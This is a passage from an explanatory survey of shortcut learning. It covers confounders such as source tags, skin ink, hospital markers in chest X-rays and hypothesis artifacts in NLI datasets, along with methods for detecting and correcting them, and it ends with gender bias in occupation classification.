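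4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes these links. Each well-separated group adds an eigenvalue close to zero, so a jump after the fourth one suggests four groups.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, wooden hurdles and other surroundings of riding. In the other two, they highlighted the source tag, in portrait and landscape pictures respectively. A person still has to judge what each group means. Like the source tag, for example, hurdles are not part of a horse.

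SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had passed the test with the tags. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. In pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue because the edges showed sky, and the network used it to recognize aeroplanes. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this problem when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The confounder arose when they prepared the pictures for the network, not when the pictures were taken or labelled.

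### Ink and scale bars on skin images

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this affects a neural network that was approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

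| | Benign moles classified as melanoma (of 107) | Melanomas detected (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 | 22 |
| Marked | 58 | 23 |
| Cropped | 3 | 23 |

Each mole appears both with and without ink, so differences between patients can't explain the extra false alarms. The study raises the possibility that ink was more common on the melanomas among the network's more than 120,000 training images. Cropping worked even better than leaving the skin unmarked, possibly because it also removed other misleading features around the mole, or because the network does better when the mole fills more of the picture.

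The study also reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random benign mole. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 when all the moles were marked, because the ink raised the scores of benign moles and melanomas alike. Most of the harm came from benign moles crossing the fixed threshold above which the network reports a melanoma. In a clinic where doctors mark only some moles, the AUC would probably fall more, since a marked benign mole could outrank an unmarked melanoma.

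In a follow-up study, Winkler, Sies and Fink added scale bars, the small rulers that show a mole's size, to images of moles. Four of the bars cut the share of benign moles that the network classified correctly to 43.9% or less, and one of these four led it to classify every benign mole as a melanoma. The researchers recommend keeping scale bars out of such images unless developers take specific measures against the effect.

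### Recognizing the hospital

Cropping can't remove a confounder that affects the whole image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports such a confounder in chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The study used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana network. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

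A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's. The combined figure is higher than either because knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia. Given the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs that the AUC compares match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it. Anyone who knows which hospital each image came from can rank those pairs correctly without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

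A second network, trained to recognize the hospital, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture to show left and right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or file compression could leave traces throughout an image.

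To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated scores, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia, but the split between hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
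| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more their rates differed, the better it did at those hospitals, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana. In the two most uneven sets, sorting by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, which is higher than the network trained with equal rates achieved from the X-rays.

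Balancing the hospitals therefore corrected the misleading test score. It is less certain that balancing also made the network better at diagnosing new patients, because the Indiana images include only 39 cases of pneumonia and the AUCs there have wide margins of error. The network trained on the natural, very uneven data from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on data from one hospital.

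Training and using a network within one hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards.

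### Beer and refried beans

A network that can recognize the clinic can predict anything that differs between the clinics' patients. Hill, Koback and Schilling demonstrated this in 2024 with knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, they trained networks to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. ZME Science reports accuracies of 63% for beans and 73% for beer, but these figures are probably AUCs, for which guessing would give 50%.

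Neither habit plausibly leaves a trace in the knee. In related work, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, identified the clinical centre from a knee X-ray with more than 95% accuracy, and the centres' patients differ. A network can therefore infer the centre from the X-ray and the likely diet from the centre. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary, mentions the beans alongside networks' ability to find chance patterns in random numbers. That is a different fault, because chance patterns disappear in tests on new patients, while real differences between centres remain.

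Hill and colleagues had little success removing the confounders. When they prevented a network from using one, such as the X-ray equipment, it learned another that it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Correcting for one confounder therefore gives little protection when many others carry the same information.

### COVID-19 and a perfect confounder

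Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams built networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, using positive images from one source and negative images from another. Every difference between the sources therefore also distinguished positive images from negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on it did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

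The researchers ruled out two other explanations for the loss in performance. The size of the network did not explain it, because simpler models lost as much. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients may have had no visible signs of the disease, but the loss remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

Heatmaps often highlighted the markers for left and right, whose style differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they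 tended to appear in positive images, and the predicted odds rose by a factor of about 700.

A perfect confounder is harder to correct than the correlation between hair color and gender in CelebA, where blond men are rare but present. The X-ray dataset has no positive images from the NIH and no negative ones from the other source, so two of the four combinations of disease and source are empty. Balancing, Group DRO and last-layer retraining all need examples of every combination. DeGrave and colleagues point out that making the representation independent of the source doesn't work either, because removing information about the source would also remove information about the disease.

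Collecting better data helps only if the new sources are comparable. DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset from images that all came from the Valencia region of Spain and were published by the same research team. But the negative images came from one hospital, and the positive ones came from several hospitals in a different period. Networks trained on this dataset again did well on new images from it and poorly on outside images.

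*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* screens datasets before anyone trains a diagnostic model on them. It uses networks called detectives to test whether a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to separate positive from negative X-rays. Both properties did so in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections assembled by medical professionals. A dataset can pass this test and still have other confounders, such as shoulder position.

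### What testing at another hospital misses

Testing on images from a hospital that supplied no training data exposed the faults in both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 networks. This kind of external test works when the confounder is absent at the new hospital or is related to the disease differently there.

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital doesn't prove that a confounder is responsible. At Mount Sinai, the software that labelled the X-rays counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. Mount Sinai's patients were also older, and many were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray. These differences can change a network's score even if it relies only on how the lungs look.

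More seriously, a network can pass a test on scans from other hospitals while relying on a confounder that is present at those hospitals too. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that detects the tube will do well at any hospital where most of the test patients have already been treated. In an emergency department, it could miss the untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis. Portable scanners pose a similar problem, because hospitals everywhere use them for patients who are too sick to move.

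DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both sets of hospitals, it raises the score at the new ones too. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. An external test should therefore include cases that have only the disease or only the suspected confounder, such as collapsed lungs without tubes.

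### Confounders that a heatmap can't locate

Heatmaps exposed the source tag because it was in a corner, away from the horse. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not which property of those pixels the classifier used. If one hospital's images are slightly sharper than another's, the lungs are sharper too. A network that uses sharpness may then produce a heatmap that highlights the lungs, just as a network that recognizes pneumonia would. Clustering the heatmaps with SpRAy doesn't solve this, because it can only separate strategies that produce different heatmaps.

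*Mask of Truth* found a case in photographs of the back of the eye where a heatmap could highlight the correct region even though the network was using the wrong feature. The study also hid parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. This gave strong evidence that networks used irrelevant regions of chest X-rays, but the scores for glaucoma, an eye disease, showed no sign of a shortcut. Like heatmaps, masking can miss a confounder that lies in the region a doctor would examine.

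DeGrave and colleagues looked for differences of any kind by training a GAN to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. It changed the opacity of the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but also the markers and the brightness of the image borders. The GAN's changes reflect differences between the two sets of images, whether or not a classifier uses them, so the researchers also ran their classifiers on the altered images. The outputs reliably changed. This shows that the alterations together affect the outputs, but measuring the effect of one feature requires editing it alone, as in the marker swap.

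*RoentMod* continues this approach with a generative model that edits chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts. A generator trained on confounded images may add the confounder along with the disease, a weakness that Denton and colleagues also encountered with faces.

### Separating the disease from the confounder

Feature disentanglement tries to make a network store the disease and the confounder in different parts of its representation. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions of it. Their networks turn an image into four numbers. Two of them, z₁, predict the disease, and the other two, z₂, predict the confounder. Training minimizes

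L_cls + λ·D(z₁, z₂)

L_cls is the average classification loss for the two predictions, D measures how strongly z₁ and z₂ depend on each other, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The benchmark includes three choices of D, as well as adversarial training, which changes a single representation until a second classifier can no longer predict the confounder from it.

One medical task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. Müller and Berens selected the training images so that 95% showed men with fluid or women without it. The other was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. The confounder was a filter that weakened one band of fine detail across the whole scan, so it had no specific location for a heatmap to show. Of the training scans, 95% had either both drusen and the filter or neither.

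The hardest test reversed these correlations. The table gives each method's AUC for the disease in that test. It also shows how often another classifier could guess the confounder from z₁ (or from the single representation in adversarial training), where 50% is chance:

| Method | Lung fluid, AUC | Sex guessed | Drusen, AUC | Filter guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
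| Balancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 | 88% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and balancing | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% |

The model trained in the ordinary way did slightly worse than guessing at predicting lung fluid, because relying on sex hurt its predictions once the correlation was reversed. Balancing the data by repeating images from the rare groups recovered most of the lost performance. The patient's sex could still be predicted from z₁ in 67% of cases, so a classifier can largely ignore a confounder that its representation contains.

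Müller and Berens conclude that distance correlation combined with balancing gave the most consistent results. Its advantage over balancing alone is small for lung fluid (0.85 against 0.84, well within the variation between training runs) and larger for drusen. Distance correlation is zero only when z₁ and z₂ are statistically independent. In the unbalanced training data, the disease and the confounder are strongly correlated, so two parts that each predict their own label well can't be independent. Penalizing their dependence therefore conflicts with accurate prediction, and balancing removes the conflict. This is probably why the combination did so much better than distance correlation alone, although mutual information did well without balancing. The mutual information method trains an extra network to estimate the dependence, which takes several times as many passes through the data.

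Maximum mean discrepancy gave poor results because it compares the overall distribution of z₁ with that of z₂, and is zero when the two are the same. If z₁ were an exact copy of z₂, the penalty would be zero even though each part completely determined the other. Minimizing it therefore doesn't force the confounder out of z₁.

These corrections matter most when the correlation is very strong. Müller and Berens varied its strength in a third task, which used handwritten digits with line thickness as the confounder. They saw no substantial benefit until more than 85% of the images with the confounder also had the target. All the methods in the benchmark need a label for the confounder. The developers of the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks would have had one for the hospital, but not for the shoulders or the file compression.

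### Current medical models

*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of work published between 2010 and 2024, found that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. The published cases therefore can't show how common the problem is among models in use.

Some recent tools make checking easier. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* introduces AutoQC, which screens large X-ray collections before training and flags images for a person to review. *SHORTKIT-ML* provides tests for shortcuts in the representations of medical images. Its developers are concerned about large pretrained models, which hospitals increasingly use as the basis for many diagnostic tools, because a confounder in the shared representation can affect every tool. One developer might balance the data for a disease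 and get a classifier that ignores the hospital, while another uses the same representation with unbalanced data and gets a classifier that relies on the hospital. Removing the confounder from the representation would protect both tools, but Müller and Berens tested this only on small networks trained from scratch.

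## Negation words in sentence-pair data

In natural language inference, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or might be true or false (neutral). The label should depend on both sentences, but in the two best-known datasets for the task, it can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. For example, words such as "no" and "nobody" in the hypothesis are correlated with the contradiction label.

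Crowd workers, paid online for small tasks, wrote the hypotheses in both the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and MultiNLI. For SNLI, which has about 550,000 pairs, they saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For MultiNLI, they did the same with premises from several kinds of text, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations.

### The crowd workers' habits

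Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give a typical example from SNLI. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The three hypotheses were:

- Entailment: the dock has three or more people on it.
- Neutral: the woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family".
- Contradiction: the woman "is not taking money" for the sticks.

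Many workers used quick methods to write a sentence for each label, such as making the statement vaguer for entailment, adding a purpose for neutral and adding "not" for contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. The instructions may have encouraged some of them. SNLI's workers saw an example in which dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of entailment.

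To find such words, the researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

log [p(word, label) / (p(word)·p(label))]

The pointwise mutual information between a word and a label is zero if they are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance. The words most typical of contradiction included "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", as well as "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Length is also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral.

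Researchers who use MultiNLI to test methods against spurious correlations treat negation in the hypothesis as the confounding attribute. LaBonte and colleagues list the number of training pairs in each of the six groups:

| | Negation | No negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 |

About 76% of the pairs with negation are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs have negation, so it helps a classifier little overall. A classifier that labeled every pair with negation "contradiction" and every other pair "entailment" would be right 38% of the time, compared with 33% for giving every pair the same label.

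### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

Two teams independently measured how much all these clues give away together, by training classifiers that never saw the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network. The table compares both with always choosing the most common label. For MultiNLI, it gives results on the same kinds of text as in training:

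| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34% | 35% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 55.5% |

Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, and on six the network without premises did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it reached 86.6% and beat the best published result for a classifier that also used the premises. Other researchers had generated that dataset automatically from an older one, so artifacts don't come only from crowd workers' writing. Poliak and colleagues also point out that some success without the premise may be legitimate, because a reader can reject an absurd hypothesis from general knowledge.

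These scores show that the clues exist, but a classifier that sees both sentences might not use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split each test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three classifiers that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard pairs. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

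Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the classifiers rely heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests some reliance, although the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons too. But a classifier that used only the same clues as the hypothesis-only one would get every hard pair wrong, so scores of 64% and 73% mean that the full classifiers also learned a good deal from the premise.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

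Comparing the two sentences doesn't guarantee understanding either. A classifier can simply check whether the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to catch three versions of this shortcut:

| Shortcut: assume that a premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
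|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The dataset contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them, and the shortcut gives the right answer only in that half. A classifier that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%.

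McCoy and colleagues tested four classifiers trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a language model from 2018. All four did well on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it didn't. BERT misclassified every pair that swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People recruited online were right on 75% of the pairs where the hypothesis follows and 77% of those where it doesn't. HANS is therefore somewhat hard for people too, but their mistakes don't come from this shortcut.

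Few training pairs in MultiNLI count against the shortcut of predicting that a hypothesis follows whenever the premise contains all its words. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs with this overlap in which the hypothesis follows, and only 261 in which it doesn't. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can label these 133 correctly and still keep the first shortcut by learning a second one, that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction.

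After 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates were added to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MultiNLI. It may have done well on HANS partly by memorizing the templates. When some templates were left out of the training data, BERT did well on some of the omitted templates but failed on others. It got every entailed passive sentence wrong, probably because the passive sentences in the added pairs were all examples of non-entailment.

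### Filtering out predictable pairs

If artifacts make many pairs too easy, one remedy is to delete those pairs. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied an algorithm called AFLite that does this without a list of suspect words:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and use it to turn all the other pairs into vectors.
2. Split these pairs at random many times, each time fitting a linear classifier on one part and predicting the labels of the other.
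3. Give each pair a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the pairs with the highest scores and repeat from step 2, until few predictable pairs remain or the dataset reaches a chosen minimum size.

They filtered SNLI down to 182,000 pairs, trained RoBERTa (a successor to BERT with more pretraining) on them, and tested it on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow:

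| Training pairs | Any words | Unbroken run | Clause or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The filtered data worked better than three times as much unfiltered data, though the last figure varied a lot between runs. RoBERTa still failed on most pairs in two of the three categories.

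Le Bras and colleagues also applied a stricter filter that left 92,000 training pairs, and they filtered the test pairs too. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% on SNLI and from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI. They take the drop as a sign that the original scores were inflated, but the filter deletes pairs that a classifier built on RoBERTa can label easily, so RoBERTa would do worse on the remainder even if it had used no artifacts. Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the deleted pairs were easy because they were clear.

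Gururangan and colleagues had already warned that filtering can create new artifacts. If someone deletes all contradictions that contain "no", the word will occur mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, which reverses the original correlation. Filtering can also remove easy pairs from which models learn useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. The researchers suggested balancing the artifacts across labels instead.

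### Training alongside a biased model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, keep all the data but make the shortcut less rewarding. They first train a deliberately biased model that sees only the suspect features. They then train the main model with its predictions combined with those of the biased model, and afterwards use the main model alone. The simplest combination, called a product of experts, multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1:

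p̂ ∝ p·b

Here p is the main model's probability and b is the biased model's. Suppose the biased model uses only negation, and gives a hypothesis with "not" an 80% probability of contradiction and 10% for each other label. If the pair is a contradiction, the combined prediction is already good, so the main model learns little from it. If the pair is an entailment, the main model must favour entailment over contradiction by more than 8 to 1 to outweigh the biased model, so it has to use other evidence.

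For HANS, Clark and colleagues gave the biased model measures of word overlap. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 67.9%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method, which weights each training pair by 1 minus the biased model's probability for the correct label, reached 69.2% on HANS. Results varied widely between runs, so these gains are uncertain.

Multiplying the main model's predictions by the biased model's assumes that, within each label, the suspect features are unrelated to everything else in the pair. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues added an artificial clue to MultiNLI, along with a second marker that showed when the clue was unreliable. The main model learned to subtract the biased model's expected answer in those cases, so it was biased against that answer when used alone. Training the main model to adjust the biased model's weight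 solved this problem, but that version gained less than two points on HANS.

The method also requires knowing the shortcut in advance. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reduces this requirement by using a hypothesis-only classifier as the biased model. This classifier can pick up any clue in the hypothesis, but it can't detect word overlap with the premise.

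### Rewriting pairs so that the label changes

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to make counterfactuals by editing either the premise or the hypothesis just enough to change the pair's label. For example, given a premise about an older man with glasses, workers changed the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", which turned a contradiction into an entailment.

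Rewriting the premise is particularly useful because the same hypothesis then appears once with each label. Every clue in the hypothesis cancels out, including those that nobody has noticed, much as White's blurred and original photographs cancelled out everything except the blur. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on different sets of pairs and tested it on original and rewritten ones:

| Training pairs | Original | Rewritten premise | Rewritten hypothesis |
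|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and rewritten | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

On test pairs with rewritten premises, a model trained on the mixed set of 8,300 pairs scored ten points higher than one trained on 500,000 original pairs. It scored lower on original pairs, partly because only a fifth of the mixed set was original.

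A hypothesis-only classifier scored 44.0% on original pairs when trained on the mixed set and 60.2% when trained on 8,300 original pairs, so the mixed set lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by about 16 points. Kaushik and colleagues compare the 44.0% with the 69.0% from training on 500,000 original pairs, which is a less fair comparison.

Rewriting hypotheses can reintroduce the correlation between negation words and contradiction. When workers changed an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was again among the words they added most often. Models trained on rewritten hypotheses alone scored only 47.4% on rewritten premises, so most of the improvement there probably comes from training on rewritten premises. Rewriting is also slow, at about four minutes per sentence.

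### UNMASK

All of these studies leave open which artifacts a particular classifier uses. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for artifacts and then test each one on the classifier:

1. A language model reads training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word.
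2. A statistical test keeps patterns that are associated with a label, and repeats the check on held-out pairs.
3. For each remaining pattern, the method looks at pairs that have the pattern but not its usual label. It continues only if the classifier predicts that label more often than it does for pairs without the pattern.
4. A language model rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label.
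5. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

On MultiNLI, 625 proposals led to ten patterns. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it:

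| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

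Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't mean a classifier uses it. The claim is true in general, but this test had only 27 rewritten pairs and, by their calculation, would have detected an effect of that size only about a third of the time. RoBERTa's results for the patterns that only BERT used are better evidence, because its effects there were below the three-point threshold in every run.

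The patterns can also serve as group labels for correcting the classifier. The best method on HANS combined a product of experts with reweighting and raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy before correction was ten points lower than in Clark and colleagues' experiments, a larger difference than the gains they reported. Retraining only the last layer, which worked well for blond men, did not help here.

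UNMASK can find only patterns that can be written as a line of code, so it misses differences in topic or style. The rewriting step often removes several patterns at once, and the measured change is then an upper limit on the effect of each one.

### Is negation spurious?

Ravuru and Srivastava treat negation as logically independent of the relation between the sentences. They contrast it with words such as "excellent" in film reviews, which express the opinion a sentiment classifier should detect. When they ran UNMASK on two sets of reviews, none of the patterns they could test passed the final step.

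But negation also carries meaning. The premise "The shop is closed on Sundays" entails the hypothesis "The shop does not open on Sundays" and contradicts the hypothesis "The shop is not closed on Sundays." Deleting "not" from either hypothesis reverses the label. Kaushik and colleagues call a feature spurious if changing it would not change the label, so negation is not spurious by their definition. Clark and colleagues likewise say that the features behind the shortcuts they study are essential to the task, so a model can't simply ignore them.

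The word "not" in a hypothesis does not reliably indicate the label unless the classifier also compares it with the premise. A direct link from "not" to contradiction, whatever the premise, is spurious. Balancing the data or rewriting premises breaks that link and leaves the classifier free to use negation together with the premise. Removing information about negation from the representation may destroy both the spurious link and this legitimate use. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions for all the patterns that BERT used, its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 points. They erased word overlap along with negation, so negation may explain only part of the loss.

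Some of UNMASK's patterns are close to real evidence. If the premise contains "all" and the hypothesis contains "none", the two probably do conflict. The rewriting step removes those words but must keep the pair a contradiction, so the conflict may become less obvious. A drop in the classifier's confidence could then mean that the new pair is harder, rather than that the classifier had used a shortcut.

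This may be why general remedies achieve less on MultiNLI than on photographs. In LaBonte and colleagues' comparison, training with balanced labels gives a worst-group accuracy of 69.2% on MultiNLI, and Group DRO raises it to 73.5%. On CelebA, Group DRO gains 23 points over the same baseline. Whitening did not significantly help an ordinary probe on MultiNLI, and it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points when Holstege and colleagues combined it with a method that removes suspect entries from the representation. They suggest that a classifier may need negation words to recognize entailment.

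### Newer language models

Ravuru and Srivastava tested no classifiers newer than BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), so their results don't show how current language models do on HANS or how much those models rely on negation. RoBERTa scored 22 points higher than BERT on HANS after ordinary training on the same MultiNLI pairs, which suggests that better pretraining reduces reliance on the word-overlap shortcut. Current models probably do better still. But HANS and its templates have been public since 2019, and a model may have been trained on them, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that it doesn't use the shortcut.

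The closest figure for a newer model comes from Qwen3-32B, a 2025 language model that UNMASK used to check labels. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 pairs from a collection chosen because people often disagree about them. This figure measures how well the model judges difficult pairs and doesn't show whether it uses artifacts.

Similar correlations exist in data about chatbots' answers. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search for patterns on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots to give better ones. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals were associated with people's preferences (odds ratio 161). The researchers did not test whether any reward model uses this pattern. As with negation, the pattern is not clearly spurious, because refusing may be the right answer to a dangerous request.

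## Gender and occupation in online biographies

A short biography usually reveals a person's occupation and gender, and many occupations have far more of one gender than the other. A classifier trained to recognize occupations (the target attribute) can therefore learn to rely on gender (the confounding attribute). This correlation partly reflects the real workforce, unlike the one involving negation words in MultiNLI, but a recruiter searching for surgeons still doesn't want software that overlooks women.

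*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard dataset for this problem, built from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The researchers searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. The dataset has 397,340 English biographies, ranging from 118,400 of professors to 1,406 of rappers. People usually write such biographies in the third person, so the researchers could infer gender from the pronouns, though only as male or female. A classifier has to predict the occupation from the biography without the sentence that states it.

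### Errors that follow the gender balance

For each occupation, the researchers compared the share of women whose occupation a classifier predicted correctly with the share of men. They tested three classifiers. One used only the list of words in the biography, one used the average of the words' vectors, and one was a neural network that read the words in order.

All three classifiers tended to miss people of the gender that was less common in an occupation. The larger an occupation's share of women, the more accurate the classifiers tended to be for women relative to men (correlations of 0.82 to 0.86). For example, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. The word-list classifier recognized 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognized. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated use, in which the people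 recognized in one round become the candidates for the next, and found that the imbalance grew with every round.

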